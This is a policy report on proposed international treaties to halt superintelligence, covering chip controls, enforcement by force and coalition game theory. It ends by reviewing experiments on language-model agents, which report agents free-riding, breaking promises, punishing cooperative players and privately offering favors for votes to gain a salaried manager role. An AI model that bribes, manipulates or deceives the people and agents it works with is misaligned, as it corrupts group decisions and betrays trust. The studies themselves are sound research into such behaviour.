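| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | An international agency reviews them; 30 days' silence normally counts as approval |
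| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay |

Under the book's draft, other council members could outvote the United States and China together on an inspection. That would make the agreement fairer to smaller states but harder for the two countries to accept. The draft also gives even the smallest member a veto over amendments, much as the test ban treaty gave vetoes to states that nobody had worried about.

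### How the draft treats outsiders

The governance team's draft relies mainly on excluding non-parties. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties, and would need permission to sell non-parties other advanced chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other. But they would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell each other chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

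A non-party could still rent computing power in a member state, under the same monitoring as everyone else, although the authors suggest that members could cut off this access too. In a separate post on non-parties, MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. This would resemble the ozone treaty's ban on CFC imports, but it is not in the draft's articles.

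Article VIII forbids members to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. MIRI interprets this duty as applying to people and companies even when they go abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-party to continue banned work would risk arrest. MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost about $5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford.

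The offers to outsiders are vaguer. A country that joins may own AI chips and use them under supervision. MIRI suggests also offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses and helping poorer countries with costs. Monitoring outsiders costs the most when few states have joined, so small countries have a reason to join late. MIRI expects the large economies to pay for most of the early monitoring.

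Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working toward superintelligence. The member should normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the data center in a military strike. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must end when the project does. The member must explain it publicly and may not use it to annex territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

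So a state can refuse to join the agreement, but the risk of attack effectively compels it to stay within the agreement's limits.

### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw to protect its supreme interests, as under the nuclear test ban, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must help officials certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must either send its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad to Council-approved custody or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it faces the same threat of force as any other non-party.

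A government that believed its supreme interests were at stake would be unlikely to spend a year giving up its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to put into practice, and cite North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing their licences. Either method would make leaving harder, but it would also let a rival damage the economy of a state that had complied with the agreement.

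Strict exit rules also discourage states from joining. A state that stays outside keeps its existing chips for as long as they work, while one that joins and later leaves loses them, so a hesitant government cannot try membership for a few years and then return to where it started.

### Can denying chips make up for missing members?

MIRI thinks the agreement could work without every state joining because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, no other country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders'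 existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

China claims Taiwan and would probably object if Taiwan joined as a state, so Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. Taiwan already does this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

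Chip denial works less well the fewer chips a dangerous project needs. The authors estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. A thousand would take about 12 days. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. An outsider might therefore be able to hide a cluster that could exceed the agreement's limit in under two weeks.

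The limit is deliberately cautious, though, and a dangerous run may need far more computation. If such a run took 10^26 operations, a thousand H100s would need more than three years to finish it. But if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, four years later the same cluster could do the equivalent work in about two weeks.

The loss of ageing chips can't offset algorithmic progress at that rate. Suppose an outsider loses a quarter of its chips every year and can't replace them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its capability still more than doubles annually. Its capability declines only if algorithms improve by less than a factor of about 1.33 a year. The restrictions on research are therefore just as important as those on chips, and much harder to enforce, because a few people can develop a new algorithm without building anything a satellite could see.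 MIRI expects a country with little computing power to need many years of research to overcome its shortage of chips.

That expectation looked safer in 2025 than it does in late 2026. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. An outsider could use a capable downloadable model in place of some of the scientists it could not hire. Scher and colleagues recognize that once such models exist, an agreement must control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

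Chinese chip production would be a smaller problem if China were a founding member, because inspectors would watch its factories too. If China stayed out or left, it could undermine the whole plan. In 2025 Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging chip industry already made some notable AI chips, while MIRI described its progress as slow.

The best evidence from late 2026 about China's own chipmaking is indirect. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States still restricted China's access to advanced chips but licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200. These restrictions would achieve little if China could already make comparable chips in large numbers. Still, a country can partly compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, and it can stockpile H200s before any embargo. Denying chips could plausibly hold back most countries,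 but it is a poor substitute for China's membership.

### Would the leading state join?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models whether a state that is ahead in an AI race would accept an agreement. The paper was written with a different enforcement method in mind, chips with built-in controls, but its model can be applied to the MIRI draft. It has four terms:

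- U(C) is the value of an equal agreement that both sides keep, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured against U(C).
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is a state's chance of winning if it defects first or, when it is deciding whether to join, if it refuses.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state prefers the agreement when

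U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

The paper suggests 1.5 for U(W) and 10% for P(doom) as reasonable values. If the leading state has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is more than the ban's value of 1, so it refuses to join. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, and it joins. It joins only when it puts the risk above about 17%, or above 37.5% if it values winning at 2.

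The state that is behind can change the leader's choice by offering a concession. In the first case, the leader needs an agreement worth more than 1.08, so terms that raise its U(C) to 1.1 would be enough. The laggard might let it keep a larger share of the permitted computing power. With a 20% chance of winning, the laggard expects only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from a race, so it could concede quite a lot and still do better than by racing.

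Concessions fail if both sides are too optimistic about winning. If the United States and China each believed they had an 80% chance, each would demand more than an equal agreement offers, and any concession that satisfied one would make the other more likely to refuse.

The model also makes joining look more attractive than it probably is, because it assumes that losing the race to a rival is no better than extinction, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. In the case where the leader joins, it would instead refuse if it thought losing the race was worth more than a quarter as much as the agreement.

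The same leader joins because the agreement is worth 1 to it and racing is worth only 0.96. If it saw a 5% chance that an outsider would cause a catastrophe despite the agreement, the agreement would be worth only 0.95, and it would rather race. So whether an agreement forms at all may depend on how well its members can restrain outsiders.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump's public statements, such as "whoever wins AI wins", suggest a high U(W) and a low P(doom). VOA reported that at a summit of Asian and Pacific governments in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A leader who valued winning at 2 and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would accept an equal agreement only if he thought his chance of winning was at most barely better than even. If he thought it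 was 80%, he would need a concession worth more than half the agreement's original value.

China's position is less clear. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But he had dismissed Amodei's proposals as a Cold War playbook. The MIRI draft would offer China more than Amodei did, since American companies could normally sell chips to a fellow member. It would also end the American lead in training larger models, which the draft lists as a drawback. In return, China would accept restrictions on research into chip manufacturing, where it is behind. China could object, as India did to the test ban, that the rules would freeze an existing advantage.

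The two governments have so far agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which they announced on 25 September. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

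Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he said they were setting up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents.

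Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

MIRI's *Summary* of its draft describes a gradual route to a ban. The United States and China would first renounce some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. They would then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most capable systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after taking these steps. By the end of November 2026, the two countries had agreed on a channel and reached an unwritten understanding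 about military uses. They had not announced any joint tracking of chips, notice of training runs or limits.

Some American politicians want a ban sooner. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the president opposes global rules, so the United States is unlikely to sign an agreement for now.

### Force against states that never joined

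The legal objection to Article XII is that it authorizes attacks the UN Charter forbids. The Charter prohibits force between states, but its Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. A training run is even further from an armed attack, since its developers may intend no harm. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but they cannot waive the rights of a state outside the agreement. The Charter also overrides treaties that conflict with it.

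Scher and colleagues reply in the article that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, and that the speed of the threat may make pre-emptive self-defense necessary. As precedents, they cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges that the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that powerful states use force to stop weapons programs, but not that it was lawful.

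The other precedent, the Security Council's power to authorize force, is a much better legal basis. If the United States and China both supported the agreement, they would still have to persuade the other three countries with vetoes, Russia, Britain and France. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first, but it lets a member attack without the Council's approval.

The other objection is that a strike could start the war it is meant to prevent. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, and any of them might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would probably attack dangerous projects with or without a treaty. Writing the threat into the treaty makes it clearer, which should deter more projects, and allows the treaty to limit the use of force. MIRI adds that inspections, dispute procedures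 and an orderly way to withdraw give states alternatives to fighting.

This is a reasonable argument for having written rules, but the rules in the draft are loose. Any member can strike without a vote. The Council reviews the strike afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A non-party that trained a model with half the computation DeepSeek used for V3 could therefore become a target, although an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

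The reply about deterrence is weakest against nuclear-armed states. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed it. Threatening to bomb a data center in Russia is less credible, because the attacker would also suffer if it carried out the threat. The proposal would keep force available as a last resort partly to deter governments that wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial. But such a government would probably see a strike on its data centers as unprovoked aggression, and would be more likely to retaliate than one that understood why the others were afraid.

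## A coalition of middle powers with the superpowers outside

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, written in late 2025 by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, proposes a ban that could begin without the United States and China, whereas the MIRI draft requires both from the start. The first members would be middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete with the two superpowers in building advanced AI. After agreeing to the ban, they would pressure the superpowers until both joined. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the plan to the AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI.

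Middle powers are unlikely to catch up by spending. American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching these sums.

### Betting on a patron

A middle power could instead support one superpower and hope to be treated well after that superpower wins. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The paper assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until the leader can overpower every other state. The wager succeeds only if the chosen superpower wins the race, keeps control of its own AI and avoids a devastating war with its rival. If each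 had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all three would be about 34%. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

This argument is much weaker if AI progress stalls before AI can automate AI research. According to the paper, outcomes would then be harder to predict, because AI would no longer determine everything else.

Forethought, a research organization, takes superintelligence just as seriously but gives middle powers different advice. It recommends that they secure access to frontier AI, build the factories and robots that powerful AI needs, and make sure any nuclear weapons they have can survive a first strike. They would then use this leverage to ensure that when somebody builds superintelligence, it refuses to crush them. This plan avoids a confrontation now, but it leaves the middle powers relying on a promise about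 how a superpower will design its AI.

### Who could bring the agreement into force

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a state could sign to show that it was willing to take part, without having to antagonize a superpower before enough allies had joined. The table shows one plausible group, with approximate 2025 figures and GDP at market exchange rates.

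| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Brazil | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **34.0%** | **29.3%** |
| Total without India | 30.5% | 11.5% |
| Total without the EU | 16.0% | 23.8% |

India's exit would leave the group far below the population threshold, and the EU's would leave it below the GDP threshold. The agreement could enter into force without any of the other members, because the EU and India together have 21.5% of world GDP and 23.3% of world population. If the EU's 27 states joined separately, states with nearly four-fifths of the EU's GDP would have to leave before the group fell short, so India would be the only state whose exit alone could block the agreement. India refused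 to join both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban.

The group could replace India with Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, which would bring it to about 21% of world population. But it would fall below 20% again if any one of those three, or Brazil or Japan, left.

The population threshold is the harder one to meet for the countries already discussing joint action. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate or find themselves "on the menu". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he described Canadian efforts to link the EU with the Pacific trade pact that the United States left in 2017. The two blocs together have about 32% of world GDP but only 13% of the world's population.

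### Penalties that rise with each breach

Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also set red lines in AI research and impose harsher penalties on non-members that crossed them. Each red line would have its own countermeasure, escalating from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

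To escape the penalties, a superpower would have to accept a verification system. The plan's suggested system is the monitoring rules in the MIRI draft. A superpower that stays outside admits no inspectors, so the members would have to learn of a breach from spies, leaks or a company's own announcements. The evidence would have to convince every member, because the plan depends on all of them acting at once.

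Joint action is supposed to make the response predictable and to spread any retaliation across the members. If Canada imposed sanctions alone, the United States could answer with a tariff on Canada and lose relatively little trade. To punish the whole group in the table, it would have to restrict trade with a third of the world economy. But joint action also lets some members obstruct the others. EU governments must agree unanimously on sanctions, for example, so a single government could keep the EU from taking part unless the new agreement bound each state directly.

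In the most extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. This raises the same legal problem as the MIRI draft's clause on force, but the practical problem is worse because weaker states would be threatening the superpowers, not the other way around as in the MIRI draft. One author, discussing the plan, gave military deterrence by middle powers a good chance of working and saw economic penalties partly as a way to gain time to prepare it.

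### Turning one superpower against the other

Amadori and colleagues expect the trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the coalition grows, much as the ozone treaty's trade bans could. They think a superpower could eventually hurt its rival badly by joining. The group in the table would have about half of world GDP if China joined, or about 60% if the United States joined instead.

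However, the first superpower to join also stops competing with its rival, which makes racing more attractive to the rival. In the AI race model that helped to test the MIRI draft, racing was worth 1.08 to the leading state and an equal agreement was worth 1, so a penalty of just over 0.08 would have been enough to make it join. If China stopped, and nobody else could compete, the American chance of winning would rise from 80% to 100% and racing would be worth 1.35. The penalty from isolation would then have to exceed 0.35 to make the United States join, over four times as much as before.

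China might still risk joining first. In the same model, racing is worth only 0.27 to China, while joining is worth 1 if the United States follows and 0 if the United States wins anyway. China should therefore join first if it sees more than a 27% chance that the United States will follow. So the expected chain of events is possible, but it is more likely to start with the superpower that is behind, and it requires a coalition that can seriously damage the superpower that is ahead.

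According to the paper, this gets harder with time because the superpowers may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory once they believe superintelligence is within reach. A leader that valued winning at 2 instead of 1.5 would keep racing alone unless isolation reduced its payoff by more than 0.8, which is most of what the agreement is worth. Amodei's September 2026 essay suggests that less time remains than in late 2025.

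### Pressing members one at a time

An early critic of the plan pointed out that the United States could pressure members separately instead of retaliating against all of them, and could make leaving early attractive even to members that had promised to share the costs. The author who replied called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

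Suppose a coalition has ten members, each of which values it at 3, and the United States can inflict losses of 10 in total. If it spreads them evenly, each member loses 1 and stays. If it threatens to inflict all 10 on one member, that member is better off leaving. The United States then doesn't have to carry out the threat, so it can make the same threat to the next member. Against the group in the table, it would only need to succeed with India.

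An exit penalty above 7 would keep the threatened member in, but a government that expected both American pressure and an exit penalty would probably never sign. The other nine members could instead promise to pay the victim just over 7, each contributing less than 0.8. The United States would then have to carry out its threat at a loss to itself and with nothing to gain. Such a common fund looks better than heavier penalties, although it would run out if the United States had the means to punish several members at once.

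The same author put most weight on conviction, arguing that a country is hard to tempt away if its leaders believe that even the best outcome of the race is an American superintelligence that in effect dismantles their state. This argument holds for a member whose exit would end the coalition, but less well for the others. Suppose a government values preventing superintelligence at 100 and puts the harm from American pressure at 5. If the coalition raises the chance of prevention by 20 percentage points with this member and 18 points without it, staying is worth only 2 to the government, less than the harm it would avoid by leaving. It therefore leaves and free-rides on the remaining members, even though it fears superintelligence as much as they do.

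Leicht makes a broader version of the objection. He credits the plan for being honest about what it would take to change AI development from outside, but he says it requires total commitment, offers no way to back out and greatly rewards defection. He doubts that anyone could persuade such varied governments to adopt it, since they are short of money and want to use what leverage they have for their own countries. The Carnegie Endowment's account of American tariffs supports his doubt in part. It says the tariffs have left countries with little capacity to think about new trade arrangements, though they have also made acting together look more urgent.

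### Chip machines, memory and dependence

The coalition's strongest leverage would be its position in the chip supply chain, above all ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea's memory chips. Japan also supplies important chemicals and equipment. The coalition would probably have to do without TSMC, because Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion and is one of the least likely places to join a campaign against the United States.

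A Dutch embargo would work slowly, because TSMC could keep using the machines it already has, at least until they needed ASML's engineers and spare parts. The United States could retaliate by withholding the light sources, made in San Diego, for ASML's most advanced machines. That would badly damage ASML, but it would not get anyone a new machine.

An embargo on Korean memory would have a quicker effect, because new AI chips are of little use without this kind of memory. But the American company Micron makes it too, and the embargo would not affect chips already in data centers. If American computing power would otherwise double in a year, and three-quarters of the memory for the new chips came from South Korea, an embargo would cut that year's growth from 100% to 25%. This would be a serious setback for American developers, but they would still have more computing power than before and could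 keep improving their algorithms.

The members would also be threatening countries they depend on. South Korea and Japan both host tens of thousands of American troops, and most European members rely on the United States through NATO. Canada sends well over half its goods exports there. China would also be a target, and the two superpowers together buy about a third of South Korea's exports. Leicht thinks that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but that using it would be "economically suicidal". He adds that they might try it anyway if their next few years go badly enough.

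The United States can also apply pressure by withholding AI. Its order in June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models showed how quickly it can do this. The more a country's businesses and hospitals come to depend on American AI, the more such an order would hurt, so members' leverage may shrink even if they keep their place in the chip industry.

### A smaller coalition that starts in Europe

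A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would begin with whichever states are willing. These could be Europe's largest economies, or just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which together have less than 2% of world GDP but are home to ASML, in the Netherlands. Canada, Japan and South Korea could join later, and the United States and China would always be welcome.

The European proposal extends an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes their claim that countries that fear for their survival will use cyberattacks or missiles against a rival's data centers to stop it from racing to superintelligence. Under the proposal, governments would announce in advance what might lead them to attack.

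| | Middle-power agreement | European coalition |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | At 20% of world GDP and population | When a few states are willing |
| Final aim | Prevent superintelligence | Put most of the computing power for frontier AI under one international body, which could develop AI or pause it |
| Red lines | Each has a set countermeasure | Announced early but deliberately ambiguous |
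| Who responds to a breach | All members together | The coalition, or any state able to act |
| Last resort | A claimed right of self-defense | Missile strikes on data centers |

No single state can stop the European coalition from starting, so India could refuse without consequences for anyone else. The coalition also offers the superpowers more. Members would share the technologies that the joint body's AI produced, and a minority of perhaps 30% could switch off the body's computers. In a body of 20 states, any six could do this, so a superpower that joined would not have to trust the majority. The European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, one of the plan's models, took a little over two years from a French declaration to working institutions. It started with six states, and Britain stayed out for two decades.

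But this coalition would start with much less power than the middle-power agreement, and its threats would depend mainly on France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons. The proposal argues that a missile strike need not provoke nuclear retaliation, because Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking it. But Ukraine was already being invaded, and Russia has replied with years of heavy conventional attacks. A French strike on an American data center would start a conflict with an ally in which France could expect to lose far more than the United States. The threat is weak by Yu's test, unless the French government believes it will lose everything anyway.

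Ambiguity makes such a threat safer to issue but less effective, because the government making it can back down without breaking its word, and the United States knows that. The middle-power agreement's automatic penalties are clear, but members must impose them even if they do more damage than anyone expected. According to the European plan, warnings would probably work mostly by alarming the public and analysts in other countries. The plan concedes that the pressure could backfire and leaves open whether the approach would do more good than harm.

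No government is known to have taken up either plan. In June 2026, ControlAI's chief executive was still campaigning for a treaty, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. Meanwhile, the EU, which the middle-power agreement could hardly do without, has been negotiating for permanent access to the best American models. The European plan's author guesses that France will not start applying this kind of pressure until AI has taken over a substantial part of AI research. Amadori and colleagues expect that economic penalties will probably no longer be enough by then.

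## AI agents as the parties

Companies and governments may eventually leave some of this bargaining to AI agents, which act over many steps on behalf of a person or organization, called the principal. An agent could negotiate and sign an agreement much faster than a diplomat, but it might refuse for different reasons than a person would. Experiments on people provide a baseline for comparison.

### What people do when somebody stays out

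In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), people played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player got 20 points and could put some or all of them into a shared pot. Each point in the pot gave every player 0.4 points, or 0.65 in a second version of the game. Before contributing, players chose whether to join an organization, and those who joined then voted on whether to create it, which required unanimity. In the theory behind the experiment, the organization punishes members who hold back. In the main sessions, it instead put each member's full 20 points into the pot. A check with real punishment found no significant difference, except that players learned more slowly. Players who didn't join could contribute nothing and still receive points from the pot.

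With the lower return, three members earned about 23 points each and the outsider up to 44, while everybody earned 20 when nobody contributed. Purely selfish players should therefore form an organization of three and let the fourth free-ride. With the higher return, members earned more than 20 points each even in an organization of two.

| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an organization formed | 95 of 220 | 132 of 220 |
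| Organizations with all four players | 79 | 90 |
| Organizations that left somebody free | 16 | 42 |
| Two joiners went ahead | 1 of 34 times | 15 of 40 |
| Three joiners went ahead | 15 of 65 | 22 of 59 |
| Four joiners went ahead | 79 of 114 | 90 of 99 |

When three players joined, they refused to go ahead without the fourth 77% of the time at the lower return and 63% of the time at the higher one. Organizations that didn't include every player formed in only 7% of all rounds at the lower return and 19% at the higher one.

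These figures overstate how stubborn people were, because each joiner held a veto. If joiners at the lower return voted independently, 61% of them must have voted yes for all three to agree 23% of the time. Joiners at the lower return also lost little by refusing. Players without an organization still contributed 4.2 points each on average, which brought their average earnings to about 22.5, so three joiners who refused gave up less than one point each. At the higher return they gave up nearly five, and they refused less often.

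Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unequal pay. But the same four players met every round, so a refusal could also teach the outsider to join next time. An earlier version of the article, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), reports that at the higher return, all eleven groups formed an organization in the next-to-last round but only six did in the last, when a refusal could no longer affect later rounds. Most groups still had enough joiners to profit from forming one, so fairness was probably at least part of the motive.

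Whatever the motive, people carried out the threat to cancel, whereas in Yu's model a proposer abandons it when carrying it out would leave them worse off. The threat partly worked. At the lower return, contributions averaged 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in a game without organizations. At the higher return, they averaged 14.1 instead of 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The drawback was that in more than half of the rounds at the lower return, no organization formed.

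A participation threshold makes the same demand part of the rules. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), players first voted on how many members an agreement needed and then decided whether to join. In theory they should vote for the efficient size and then reach it, and the thresholds were highly effective in the laboratory. McEvoy (2008) tested agreements whose members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement themselves. This lowered contributions to the public good, but requiring everyone to join raised them significantly.

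### Language models choosing between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a similar game with seven copies of a language model for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then got 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed all 20 tokens, and 40 if nobody contributed.

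The agents could not talk to one another, and their prompts did not specify a goal. The table separates ordinary chat models from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents count as free riders if they contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
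| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
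| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Ordinary models contributed 15.4 tokens on average and reasoning models 9.5. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3, and about 93% of them had chosen the group with sanctions by the end. People also punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse.

The title overstates the pattern somewhat. o3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions and never free-rode. Two of the five reasoning results also come from a single run. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than the other reasoning models but earned less than the 40 tokens that came from contributing nothing. Its agents must have punished heavily, because only punishment lowers the group's total earnings in this game.

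The larger problem for studying holdouts is that each group had its own pot, so an agent that avoided the sanctions also lost its share of what the other group produced. In the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, as in a safety agreement, outsiders benefited from the members' restraint. The results are therefore evidence of which models accept rules that come with exclusive benefits, but much weaker evidence of which would free-ride on an agreement.

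### Agents that punish the wrong party

People usually contribute more when they can punish one another. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether this holds for Qwen 2.5, an open model that comes in several sizes. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. In one condition they could also assign punishment points, each of which took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

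| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment lowered the agents' final contributions at every model size, by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens, whereas it raises people's contributions by about 12. At three sizes, the agents that contributed more received clearly more punishment. The largest model instead mostly punished low contributors.

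Agents that had just been punished were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next round, so revenge doesn't explain the pattern. Without punishment, people's contributions fall steadily, whereas the models' mostly held steady or rose. This explains part of the contrast with people, because punishment usually had no decline to prevent among the models. But agents that ended at 8 tokens out of 20 could still have contributed much more.

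This working draft by one researcher tested models far smaller than frontier models. Teo warns that the targeting results changed with the wording of the prompt. Also, when the software couldn't read an answer, it recorded no punishment. The results are a reason to test agents before giving them the power to enforce an agreement, but they don't show that current agents would misuse that power.

### Managers, elections and newer models

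In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent, the manager, the power to punish. Groups of five agents played 20 rounds, using models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. Groups of Grok agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager or any messages, and 100% with a manager. Cooperation among Qwen Plus agents rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but they still broke many of their promises.

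This evidence for compulsion is weaker than it looks. The study counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, even a single token. The groups with a manager could also exchange messages, while the baseline groups could not. In a separate test without a manager, messages raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so messages may account for most of the gain. The baselines are also unstable. Without a manager or messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

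The results for mixed groups are more relevant to the problem of a lone holdout. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time without a manager. When a group contained both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell toward zero by the last round. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models privately offered favors in exchange for votes to win or keep it.

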